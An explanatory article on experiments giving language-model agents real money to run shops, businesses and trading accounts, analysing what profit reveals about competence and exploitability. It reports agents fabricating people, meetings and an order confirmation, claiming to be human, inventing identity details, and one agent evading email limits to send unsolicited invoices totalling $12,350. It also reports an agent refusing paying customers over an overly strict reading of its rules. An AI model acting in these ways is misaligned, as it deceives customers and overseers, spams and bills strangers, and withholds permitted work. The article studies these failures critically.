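# Language-model agents with real money: what shops, fundraisers and trading accounts measure about strategic ability

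## Giving a language model real money and a task

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces more text. Since 2023, researchers, companies and hobbyists have connected language models to real shops, bank accounts, fundraising pages and crypto wallets, given them a goal such as making a profit, and let them deal with customers, donors, traders and people trying to trick them. A real-stakes deployment is an experiment of this kind, in which the model's choices move money or goods that somebody owns. Operators typically put up between a few hundred dollars and $10,000 per model, and the run lasts from a day to a few months.

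The operators want to know how well a model can plan and bargain over a long period among people who have their own aims. They use money largely because it is easy to count, but it is a crude measure of ability. A shop may turn a profit because the model runs it well, because it got lucky, because programmers surrounded the model with good software, or because people find an AI shopkeeper funny and buy things to see what happens. A shop that does well with friendly customers may still be easy for an unfriendly one to exploit. In many of these experiments, the operators also hope to learn from a few hundred dollars how the same systems would behave with far more at risk, which is harder to check.

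### Agents and scaffolds

A language model cannot buy anything by itself. It needs a program that runs it in a loop. The program sends the model text containing its instructions, its notes and any new events, such as an email or a sale. The model's reply includes a request, such as a web search or an order for stock. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. An agent is a language model that runs in such a loop with tools, so that it can act over hours, days or months instead of only answering. The software around the model (instructions, memory, tools, checks and limits) is called the scaffold, or in some sources the "harness".

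In *Project Vend*, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI systems for safety, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. They instructed the model in writing that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to generate profits and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model could search the web for products, change the prices at the checkout and chat on the workplace messaging service Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could also message wholesalers and the people who restocked the shelves. Andon Labs staff played both parts, without revealing that they were the wholesaler. The model kept notes because the shop's full history would have exceeded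 the amount of text it could process at once.

Other scaffolds restrict the model much more. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, a crypto-trading event in which agents had to end each turn of the loop with exactly one action: buy, sell or observe. Before any money moved, separate software rejected trades that broke the limits on size or price, and no agent could withdraw funds. Such limits hold whatever the model writes, whereas an instruction in the prompt only makes some outputs more likely.

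### Two proposals from 2023

The first widely followed attempt had almost no scaffold. On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI unveiled GPT-4, the designer and writer Jackson Greathouse Fall gave the model a prompt that named it HustleGPT. Its only goal was to turn $100 into "as much money as possible in the shortest time possible", with no illegal activity or manual labour. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they’re using it*, quotes the full prompt. In place of software tools, Fall promised to carry out all the model's instructions himself and keep it informed of the cash total. GPT-4 proposed a website of affiliate links to eco-friendly products, and Fall bought a domain name for less than $10.

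He also posted the experiment on Twitter and promised daily updates for 30 days, according to The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT*. Within weeks his following grew from fewer than 4,000 people to more than 96,000, and other users took up the "HustleGPT challenge" with businesses of their own. This publicity made the experiment nearly useless as a measurement, because anyone with that many followers can make money from them, and these people had come to watch the stunt.

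That summer Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, turned a similar idea into a formal test. Fortune (2023) reported it in June, before his book *The Coming Wave* came out, and he described it himself in July in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023). Alan Turing's 1950 test asks whether a judge, chatting by text, can tell a machine from a person. Suleyman thought that language models had nearly passed it, but that this revealed little about what they could do in the world. He proposed giving a system $100,000 to invest and telling it to "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". The system would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A human would still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the papers. He guessed that this might be as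 little as two years away, and he wanted a public conversation, and probably a pause, before anyone tried it in the real world.

The test is simple, but a pass would be hard to interpret. Suleyman gives no estimate of how often a capable person with $100,000 would reach the million, so there is no human baseline for a machine's result. If a hundred systems tried and one succeeded, it might just have been lucky. The test would also fail both a system that ended with $600,000 and one that lost everything.

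### What games offer and shops do not

Before these experiments, AI researchers had mostly used games to study strategic ability, meaning skill at choosing well when the result depends on what others choose. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate and betray one another, but the rulebook defines the legal moves and anyone can count who holds which territory. Poker is scored in chips. Some games also have a known standard of best play, the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, such that nobody gains by changing only their own. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes equilibrium as widely accepted as the right standard for two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss.

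It also allows an exact measure of weakness. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on modelling opponents in poker-like games, defines the exploitability of a strategy as the extra payoff an opponent can get, relative to equilibrium, by countering it as well as possible. For a two-player game of this kind it comes to

exploitability(σ) = v − min over τ of u(σ, τ)

where σ is the player's strategy, τ the opponent's, u(σ, τ) the player's average winnings when the two meet, and v what the player would win on average if both sides played the equilibrium. Take rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a round. Equilibrium play is to choose at random, and v is zero. A player who always shows rock loses a dollar every round to an opponent who always shows paper, so the exploitability of "always rock" is $1, the highest possible. Yet the same player wins a dollar every round against someone who always shows scissors.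 Good earnings against one opponent are no protection against the next.

Even in poker, this exact calculation soon becomes impractical as games get larger. *StratFormer* uses Leduc Hold'em, a toy version with six cards and 936 distinguishable situations, because a computer can solve it outright. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has roughly 10^14 decision points, and *Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes the calculation as barely feasible for that game and out of reach for the no-limit version. When exact calculation is out of reach, researchers build the best attacker they can and record how much it wins, which gives only a lower bound on the true figure. *DeepStack* (2017), on a poker program of that name, reports that such an attacker won four times as much against older competition programs as it would against a player who folded every hand.

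With three or more players, equilibrium play is no longer a reliable standard. *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) illustrates this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. Spacing three stands evenly is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to do it. If each player works out a different equilibrium and takes a place in it, two players can end up side by side.

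Strategic ability is even harder to measure in a real shop. Nobody can list all the possible moves, since a customer may haggle, propose a new product or forge a document. Most trades leave both sides better off, so one side's gain does not measure the other's loss. Nobody knows the most that a shop run from an office refrigerator could earn in a month.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) make a case for real-world tests in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They argue that automatically graded tests can overstate or understate a model's ability. Developers can train a model on any task specified precisely enough to grade automatically, so a high score may not carry over to ordinary work. A low score may result from an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a CAPTCHA (the puzzle a website sets to keep out bots). They want to supplement these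 tests with a few long, messy tasks among live users and services, where people read the logs of what the agent did and help it past irrelevant obstacles.

Anthropic had a narrower reason for running the office shop. A model's economic usefulness depends on whether it can work for days or weeks without help, which Andon Labs had already tested in simulation. *Vending-Bench 2*, the newer version of that simulation, covers a year of imaginary trade and averages the final bank balance over five runs. The office shop's results can't be averaged this way because the same month can't be repeated.

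Kapoor and colleagues concede that, with so few runs, results can vary more from one run to the next than between two agents. These experiments are therefore better at showing what an agent can do than at ranking agents, but several operators still publish rankings. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi and Polymarket, exchanges where people bet on real events. It presents account value as a score that clever prompting can't manipulate. Prompting can't change how the balance is calculated, but it is unclear how much of the balance reflects skill.

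### Five terms at a lemonade stand

Suppose a child starts a lemonade stand with $20 from a parent. Everyone the child deals with, from the grocer to the passer-by, is a counterparty.

*Competence* is how well an agent reaches its goal when those it deals with act in good faith. For example, a competent child running a lemonade stand buys enough lemons for a hot Saturday and charges more for each cup than it costs to make.

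*Exploitability*, a term from games, is the most that a counterparty could take from the agent by playing as well as possible against it. If the child believes anyone who says "your mother promised me a free one", a neighbour can repeat the claim until the stock is gone. In Freysa, a 2024 crypto game, strangers paid to try similar tricks on an agent that guarded a prize. The most that any customer has taken so far is only a lower bound on exploitability, as in no-limit poker.

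A *stake* is what a particular party stands to gain or lose. The parent has $20 at stake, while the customer risks the price of a cup and possibly an upset stomach.

A *bounded stake* has a fixed ceiling on what the operator can lose, as when a parent puts $20 into a lemonade stand, refuses to add more and forbids borrowing. Zhang and colleagues limited their trading accounts in the same way, so the accounts could not borrow, be overdrawn or receive more money. The ceiling protects only the operator, and a bad batch of lemonade can still cost a customer much more than $20.

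A *baseline* is a simple point of comparison, such as the result of doing nothing, acting at random or giving a human the same job. A stand that starts the day with $20 and closes with $18 has done worse than doing nothing, which would have left it with $20.

### The main deployments

After the office shop, agents worked in less sheltered settings. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) covers a shop in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers a café in Stockholm that an agent named Mona ran with full operational authority. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the company Bottleneck Labs gave one agent an existing phone app to grow. In its later *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents had to make money however they could. Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses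 for 77 Hours* (2026) sets out the rules of Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which the models also chose the business. Unlike these projects, the one in Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* was a charity drive, in which four agents shared a chat room that was open to the public.

| Date and length | Deployment and operator | Money at risk | Counterparties | Score | Account by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
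| 2025, about a month | Project Vend, office shop; Anthropic and Andon Labs | The shop's opening balance | Anthropic employees; Andon Labs staff as wholesaler | Profit | Anthropic |
| 2025, 30 days | AI Village fundraiser; AI Digest | Donors' gifts | Donors and chat visitors | Sum raised for charity | Tekofsky |
| 2025 | Newsroom shop; Anthropic and Andon Labs | The shop's cash and stock | Journalists | Profit | PYMNTS |
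| January–March 2026, 57 days | Prediction Arena; Arcada Labs | $10,000 per model | Other traders on two exchanges | Account value | Zhang and colleagues |
| Reported April 2026, 21 days | DX Terminal Pro; DX Research Group | Users' own cryptocurrency, in 3,505 vaults | Other agents in the same market | Fidelity to users' instructions; valid trades completed | Barton and colleagues |
| 2026 | Shop in San Francisco; Andon Labs | A three-year lease | Shoppers | Profit | Kapoor and colleagues |
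| Spring 2026 | Café in Stockholm; Andon Labs | A lease and a budget | Café customers | The café's trade | PYMNTS |
| 2026, 24 hours | Existing phone app; Bottleneck Labs | $350 | Current and possible users | Balance, users, revenue | Bottleneck Labs |
| Reported September 2026, 72 hours | Seven new businesses; Bottleneck Labs | $300 per agent | Anyone the agents could reach online | Money made | Bottleneck Labs |
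| From 30 November 2026, 77 hours | Make Me a Million-Bench; Andon Labs | $1,000 for each of 15 businesses | Online customers | Average profit per business | Faisal |

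## The office shop: what profit shows about competence

Anthropic's office shop was run by an agent that staff nicknamed Claudius. It started with $1,000 and finished with just under $800, according to TIME, or around $770, according to Inc. Anthropic's chart of the shop's value, as described by The Decoder, runs from 13 March to 17 April 2025, so Claudius lost more than a fifth of its money in five weeks. Whether this makes the model a bad shopkeeper depends on where the money went and how closely the shop resembled an ordinary business.

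### Real customers, simulated suppliers

The customers, the goods and the payments were real. Employees paid for snacks at the iPad and for special orders through Venmo, a US payment app. The email tool was fake and reached only Andon Labs, which posed as the wholesaler. In *Autonomous Organizations*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Andon Labs' founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund said the agent's bank account was an entry in their own database, which showed what customers had paid. By then they were also reviewing every big purchase. They let most through, but Backlund said they would stop an agent that someone had tricked into ordering, say, a $6,000 titanium cube.

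Claudius therefore faced real demand but a supplier with no reason to cheat it. A real wholesaler might have overcharged, delivered late or ignored such a small customer, and phase one did not show how the agent would have coped with these problems.

The founders recall in Latent Space's 2026 podcast episode *Reality* that they built the first version in about three days. They took the code of Vending-Bench, their simulated vending business, and replaced the simulated sales with real ones. They expected Claudius to study the sales figures, try new snacks and keep the ones that sold. They hadn't planned for special orders, but employees could message the agent and began asking for things, and these requests soon became the most interesting part of the business. The experiment was designed around stocking a fridge but became one about quoting prices to individual customers, which is harder.

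### Where the money went

A shop's profit over a month can be written as

profit = sum over products of (price − unit cost) × quantity sold − giveaways − fixed costs

The price is what the customer pays after any discount, and the difference in brackets is the margin. Giveaways count at what the shop paid for them. Fixed costs do not depend on how much the shop sells. Suppose a shop buys cans of soda at $1 each, sells twenty at $2.50, gives away three and pays a fixed $20 for restocking. Its profit is 20 × $1.50 − $3 − $20, or $7. Claudius owed Andon Labs an hourly fee for physical work. Anthropic's published instructions mention no rent and no bill for running the model, both of which an outside business would have to pay.

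Claudius lost the most money by selling items below cost. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a metal about as dense as gold, and others joined in. The agent quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. TIME reports that it ordered around 40 and sold most at a loss, so the cubes' popularity hurt the shop. Anthropic attributes the steepest fall in the shop's value to this purchase. A loss of $5 on each of 40 cubes would come to $200, about as much as the shop lost in the whole run.

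Discounts also cut into the margin. Claudius offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers, so it could make money on those sales only if the list price was more than a third above cost. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that the agent often gave in to appeals to fairness, such as a complaint that a colleague had got a code. It also gave some goods away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. For a time it told customers to send their money to a Venmo account that did not exist, so the shop would have received nothing for goods bought that way.

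Other mistakes affected how much the shop sold and at what price. Claudius charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that offered it for free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price in response to high demand only once in five weeks, when Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin, went from $2.50 to $2.95. With so few price changes, it could not find out what customers would be willing to pay.

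One of Claudius's worst decisions does not appear in the accounts. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It passed up $85 before delivery and labour, roughly two-fifths of what the shop lost over the whole period. Profit includes only the deals that took place, so it can't show how much more an agent could have earned.

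Claudius also did some things well that its profit doesn't show. It quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods when someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk. It reordered low stock and adopted an employee's suggestion to offer pre-orders for unusual items. It was decent at finding goods but bad at pricing them. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Petersson and Backlund had hoped for something more like an entrepreneur, who might wait until five other people had asked for a product before stocking it.

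Agents also managed cash poorly, at least in the real shops that Andon Labs ran by mid-2025. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution about an agent with roughly $1,600 that tried to buy five items at about $500 each. When it got an error because it could not afford all five, it bought three and had about $100 left. Even if all three later sold at a profit, the shop would have come close to bankruptcy, and its final balance would not reflect that.

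### The identity episode

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When an employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". Overnight it wrote that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon The Simpsons, to sign its contract with Andon Labs. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team.

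The date, 1 April, seems to have given the agent a way to explain why it had claimed to be human. It wrote in its notes that it had met with Anthropic security and learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place. The agent gave the baffled staff the same explanation and resumed selling snacks.

According to Petersson, the trouble began in a conversation with Backlund, who answered the agent's formal business letters with very short messages. Claudius first described itself as a person in that exchange, and then did the same in its conversations with customers. The episode lasted more than 36 hours. Neither company had staged it, although the set-up did involve some deception, since Claudius was using Slack but had been told in its instructions that it was using email.

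The agent's loop makes this kind of drift possible, because an invented visit to sign a contract becomes part of the record from which the model produces its next message. Once that record includes the shopkeeper signing papers in person, the model is likely to keep writing as a shopkeeper with a body. Petersson guesses that the agent recovered in the same way, because its notes of the imaginary meeting happened to cancel the earlier story. This is speculation, and Anthropic says it does not know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered.

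Backlund described smaller cases of the same pattern. Claudius once mentioned a friend it had met at an international snack conference. When employees suggested inviting the friend to speak at the office, Claudius wrote that the two had only chatted briefly. In another case, Andon Labs asked an agent to prove that it had placed an order, and the agent sent itself a fake confirmation and forwarded it as evidence.

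We can't estimate from one episode in one run how often such things happen, and newer models may be less prone to them. But the episode shows why an hour-long test could miss the problem, since in this case a false statement survived overnight and passed from one conversation to another. It also had little to do with the shop's finances, since Claudius could have spent the same day and a half claiming to be human in a month when the shop made money.

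### New models, new tools and more fridges

Phase two has no exact starting date, because Andon Labs kept changing the software as the shop ran. Claude Sonnet 4.0 replaced Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4.5 later replaced Sonnet 4.0. The business, which Claudius had named "Vendings and Stuff", gained a second machine in San Francisco and branches in Anthropic's New York and London offices.

Many of the new tools addressed specific weaknesses from phase one. The inventory list now showed what the shop had paid for each item, so the agent could see when a price was below cost. Payment links let it collect money before it ordered anything. It also got a customer-records system for tracking orders and deliveries, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. Under a new procedure, the agent had to check the price and delivery date of a new product with its research tools before quoting either, a change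 Anthropic considers among the most effective. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, and both became more realistic.

Backlund told Latent Space that the founders also split Claudius into parallel copies that shared some memory. A single agent might have had ten Slack conversations going at once and kept jumping between unrelated orders. Each copy could handle one conversation, while customers still felt they were dealing with one shopkeeper.

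A separate agent called Clothius designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. Even some tungsten cubes became profitable, which was much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave them in-house. If the shop's accounts did not include the cost of that machine, part of the profit was a subsidy from Andon Labs.

Anthropic reported that weeks with a negative margin had largely disappeared as phase two went on. Earlier the same year, Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) described weaker results from seven machines at several AI and related companies. Total sales exceeded $14,000, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help. The two accounts are consistent if the profits at Anthropic were small or came mostly in the autumn.

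### The CEO agent

The most ambitious addition was a second agent to supervise Claudius. Petersson and Backlund wanted a counterweight to Claudius's generosity, so they made this agent chief executive, named it Seymour Cash and instructed it to put profit first. Cash set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back in a shared Slack channel. In one message Cash required its own approval for every financial decision, banned margins below 50% and set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000. The shop had taken $2,649.20 of that, and Cash put the remaining gap at $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low.

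After Cash arrived, the shop gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many.

Refunds can easily cancel out the gain from fewer discounts, because a discount gives up only part of the price while a refund gives up all of it. A hypothetical shop that grants 100 discounts of $1 and 10 refunds of $10 in a month loses $200. If discounts then fall by 80% and refunds triple, it loses $20 on discounts and $300 on refunds, which leaves it $120 worse off. The real effect depends on the number and size of the discounts and refunds, not just the percentage changes. Anthropic itself suggests that the business may have started to make money in spite of its CEO.

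Backlund remembers Cash as strict at first. Claudius would then explain that a certain customer was in a difficult situation, Cash would agree to an exception, and after enough messages the two held the same view. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and so shared the same blind spots. Petersson hypothesizes that hours of conversation filled the agents' context with their own words, which drew them back towards the helpful assistant they had been trained to be. Some nights they exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. More forceful instructions eventually stopped this.

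Better models seem to have made the arrangement more useful. By 2026 the shop was running on a newer version of Sonnet, and Backlund said the agents had divided the work fairly well. Cash handled new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius dealt with daily requests and was less inclined to quote prices too low. They still interfered with each other's work. Cash once told Claudius not to buy an item because Cash would buy it, but Claudius was already at the checkout and completed the purchase before reading the message.

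### What else could have raised the profits

The shop did better in phase two, but the model, instructions, tools, range of goods and number of fridges all changed within a few months. Anthropic writes of the improvement that "the numbers largely speak for themselves", but its profit chart combines all locations. Extra fridges can therefore raise the total even if the agent runs each one exactly as before, as long as it sells at a profit.

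Anthropic had offices in three cities and could have kept the old model and tools in one of them as a control. The comparison would have been rough, because London staff may not shop like those in San Francisco, but it would have given some idea of how much the upgrade helped. But Anthropic opened the new branches because employees outside San Francisco felt left out.

No human ever ran the shop for comparison. Anthropic judged that Claudius fell short of what one would expect from a human manager. That is surely right about the Irn-Bru, but it is harder to say how much the shop should have made that month. Backlund thinks that any adult could run a vending machine, and that a simple program that reorders whatever sells could too. Such a program would make a good baseline. If it charged 50% above cost and took payment in advance, it could not have lost money on a tungsten cube, though it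 might have sold too little to cover the restocking fee. Claudius's loss of about $200 looks like a modest failure in a poor location if a person in the same office would have made $50, but much worse if the person would have made $2,000.

The customers are another problem, because they worked for the company that made the model. Troy said that at a certain point it becomes funny for lots of people to order tungsten cubes from an AI that controls a refrigerator. An ordinary vending machine doesn't benefit from that kind of demand. Some employees also tried to trick the agent, as reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later did. Losses to such tricks reflect how easy the agent is to exploit more than how competent it is. Petersson argued that the simulation is a better guide than a shop in an AI lab to how an agent would do if nobody knew a language model was in charge. Backlund was less sure,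 because he expects people to mess with any agent they can chat to, which would make handling pranks part of running a shop.

Anthropic acknowledges that the shop did better partly because employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, although many moved on to other tricks. Fewer requests for discounts would mean fewer discounts even if the agent's judgment stayed the same. This may explain some of the 80% fall in discounts after the CEO's arrival.

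The accounts also leave out losses that people prevented. At one of Andon Labs' shops, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 launched a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders, and it accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. After someone asked whether this was financially viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance, reporting costs of about $493,000 against $40 of revenue, and eventually cancelled the orders. A shop that had to honour its sales would have gone bankrupt many times over. Andon Labs reports that a reminder of the profit goal, from its staff or a well-meaning customer, often put an agent back on track, so the profit of such a shop depends partly on the people watching it.

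The individual mistakes are better evidence of competence than total profit. In phase one, Claudius often sold goods for less than they cost. In phase two, it could see the costs and had to check its prices, and it got much better at setting profitable ones. The newer models may explain some of the improvement, but the mistake, the remedy and the improvement all concern pricing. A change in monthly profit is much harder to trace to a particular cause, because profit also depends on the number of fridges and the mood of the staff.

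Anthropic could reply that it never set out to measure competence precisely. It says it ran the shop partly because simulations have limits and real customers created situations that nobody had foreseen. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, described the approach in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* as running "as many weird experiments as possible" to see what happens. For that purpose, it makes sense to fix each problem as it turns up and to welcome customers who cause trouble. A single incident, such as an agent claiming to be wearing a blazer, is enough to show that a failure is possible, even without a control shop for comparison.

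This is a good defence of the experiment, but Anthropic also used it to make a forecast. After phase one, it concluded that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", because better tools and models could probably fix most of what had gone wrong. The improvement in pricing fits that forecast. But Anthropic expects companies to adopt such managers once they are competitive with people at a lower cost, and its shop had no human manager for comparison and no full account of the agent's running costs.

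## Businesses open to the public: profit, effort and harm to others

Almost all the customers of Anthropic's office shop worked for Anthropic, which had made the shop's model. In 2026, Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs let agents sell to the general public through businesses that ran for between a day and several months. None of these businesses had made a profit by the latest published figures. Profit alone doesn't show how hard an agent tried or whether it bothered people. Some agents lost little because they hardly tried to sell anything, while others pestered hundreds of strangers and still earned nothing.

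### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

On 5 December 2026 Andon Labs published the results of Make Me a Million-Bench. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. They had to think of their own products, build websites and find customers. Faisal reports that every business came with a US bank account, a debit card, web hosting, a browser, email and a way to take card payments. An agent could also start sub-agents to take over part of its work.

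The rules required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours and a product that customers could not get just by asking a chatbot. They also banned cold outreach, meaning sales messages to people who have not asked for them. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

All 15 lost money. Andon Labs lists the result of each one. Adding a model's revenue to its total loss gives roughly what it spent:

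| Model | Results of the five businesses | Average | Sales | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | −$18, −$30, −$64, −$81, −$254 | −$89 | 0 | $0 | $447 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | −$95, −$104, −$134, −$177, −$503 | −$203 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | −$130, −$265, −$273, −$303, −$311 | −$256 | 1 | $128 | $1,410 |

Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, so Astra won without selling anything. Astra's Exhibit Volume had no customers and the smallest loss of any business in the test. Fable's Same Day Funeral Programs had the most revenue, $338 from two orders, but also the largest loss, because Fable spent about $840 on it.

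With only five businesses per model, one bad result can move the average a long way. Without the funeral programmes, Fable's average loss would have been $128 instead of $203. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error of the average:

standard error = s / √n

Here n is the number of results and s is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around the average. Fable's results have a standard deviation of about $171, so the standard error of its average is $171 / √5, or about $76. Astra's standard error is about $43. The gap between the two averages is $113, with a standard error of √(76² + 43²), or about $88. The gap is only 1.3 times its standard error, which is weak evidence that one model is better than the other.

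Shuffling the results gives another check on the same point. The ten results of Astra and Fable can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, and about a quarter of these divisions produce a gap at least as large as the real one, so the gap could easily have come about by chance. Chance is a less plausible explanation for Astra's lead over Neon, since fewer than 2% of the possible divisions produce a gap that large.

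The agents also differed in behaviour that didn't count towards the ranking. According to Faisal, Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses, and it read the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Fable would not enter a false date of birth on a sign-up form, calling it "a false statement about identity". Neon twice made up a date of birth, and it promised customers things it did not yet have.

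People evidently did some of the work in the test, although Faisal writes that it allowed no human help. Astra filed 21 requests for help, and Neon completed tasks that the other two models sent to a human. Neon was the most independent of the three, perhaps partly because it was the least careful about what it told people.

### Doing nothing as a baseline

An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have scored $0 and beaten all 15 businesses. Andon Labs wrote that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. Astra did not fully act on it. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising, and its five businesses lost $447 in total.

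Whether Astra showed good judgement depends on how much a new business could earn in 77 hours. If nobody could have made money, the best possible result was zero, and Astra came closest to it. If a capable person could have made $200, Astra missed an opportunity, and Fable's 11 sales are a better sign of ability than Astra's small losses. Andon Labs could test this by asking people to start businesses under the same rules.

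Fable's advertising results give a rough idea of how far it was from breaking even. All 12 sales in the test came through Google Ads. Faisal reports that 1.7% of the clicks on Fable's adverts led to a purchase, against about 4% for a typical business run by people. Fable therefore got its 11 sales from about 650 clicks, with average revenue of $63 per sale. At a 4% rate, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,640 in revenue, nearly enough to cover the $1,711 that Fable spent, assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil. A 4% rate is a high standard for a three-day-old business, because a typical business has been open longer and may have reviews or a familiar name. Fable finished second to an agent with no customers, but the comparison suggests that it was closer to a working business than that ranking implies.

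The published losses leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not disclose. An idle agent would avoid most of that cost, so the busier businesses did worse relative to doing nothing than the ranking shows.

### How a short run punishes investment

New businesses usually spend money before they earn any. Suppose an agent spends K dollars on a website and test adverts, and then earns m dollars a day after paying its running costs. Its total profit after T days is

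profit = m × T − K

and it breaks even after K / m days. With $200 of initial spending and $10 a day afterwards, that takes 20 days. After 77 hours, or 3.2 days, the business has lost $168 and ranks below an agent that registered a web address for $18 and gave up. After 90 days it has made $700, while the other agent is still $18 down.

A short contest therefore rewards agents for not investing. The time of year also matters. Fable's Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177 in a run that ended about three weeks before Christmas. Andon Labs' simulated vending business runs for a year, which gives early spending time to pay off. GPT-6 Astra averaged about $15,500 in that simulation, while a later version of the model sold nothing in the real test.

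More time might not have saved every business. Rescheck Desk, through which Fable sold energy-code reports to builders applying for permits, took $316 from four sales and lost $134, so it spent about $450, or $112 for each $79 sale. A longer run might have made it profitable if most of that money went on setup and on adverts that Fable could have dropped once it saw that they failed, but would only have increased the loss if every new customer cost $112 in advertising. Telling which was the case would require daily spending figures, and 77 hours is a very short time to see a trend.

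### Spam and invoices

Bottleneck Labs ran two tests with fewer restrictions. In July 2026 it gave an agent running on GPT 5.6 Sol an existing iPhone app called GutCheck, a computer, $350 and 24 hours, and told it to grow the business as much as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* reports that the agent looked for ways to reach new users, but software that blocks bots kept it off Reddit and the product-listing site Product Hunt, and it could not log in properly to buy adverts from Apple or Meta.

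It then paid a user-testing service $99.50 for 50 testers, which accounts for the entire fall in its balance. It set up the campaign to encourage these paid testers to pay for the app. It also repeatedly emailed people who had tried a test version, and in the last 12 hours it changed the price six times before finally making the app free. After a day, GutCheck had gone from 61 users to 66 and had no new revenue.

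The test's headline loss was $447, but only $99.50 left the agent's accounts. The rest was presumably the cost of running the model, which would be more than three times what the agent spent on the business.

Some people were happy to deal with the agent. It asked the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome whether it could promote GutCheck on the group's forum, and he agreed. When a bot check stopped the agent from posting, he also agreed to post on its behalf. This was reasonable marketing, but it counted for no more than the purchased testers.

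In its later test, published in September, Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They earned nothing, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. Together they sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors to their websites. They spent about $360 on goods and services, and running the models cost around $2,800. Almost every agent set its own loop to pause for most of the time, and one running on Meta's Muse paused for more than 40 hours in a row. An agent that paused for all 72 hours and spent nothing would have done at least as well as any of the seven.

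An agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 caused the most trouble. It sold reviews of public software projects and began by sending the owners free reports. When its email provider limited how many messages it could send, it paid for another service, sent 113 more and was blocked there as well. It then noticed that the payment company Stripe emails invoices to customers, and used it to send 50 invoices to people who had ordered nothing. The invoices were for $49 to $599 each and totaled $12,350. In its reasoning, the agent considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that the invoices were "a legitimate sales action", since the recipients had already received a free report.

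An agent running on xAI's Grok 4.5 used the same trick to get another $81, bringing the total to the $12,431 in Bottleneck Labs' headline. The agent had already collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from the technology forum Hacker News to advertise a CV-rewriting service. One of the job seekers complained publicly that the emails were arriving about three times a day.

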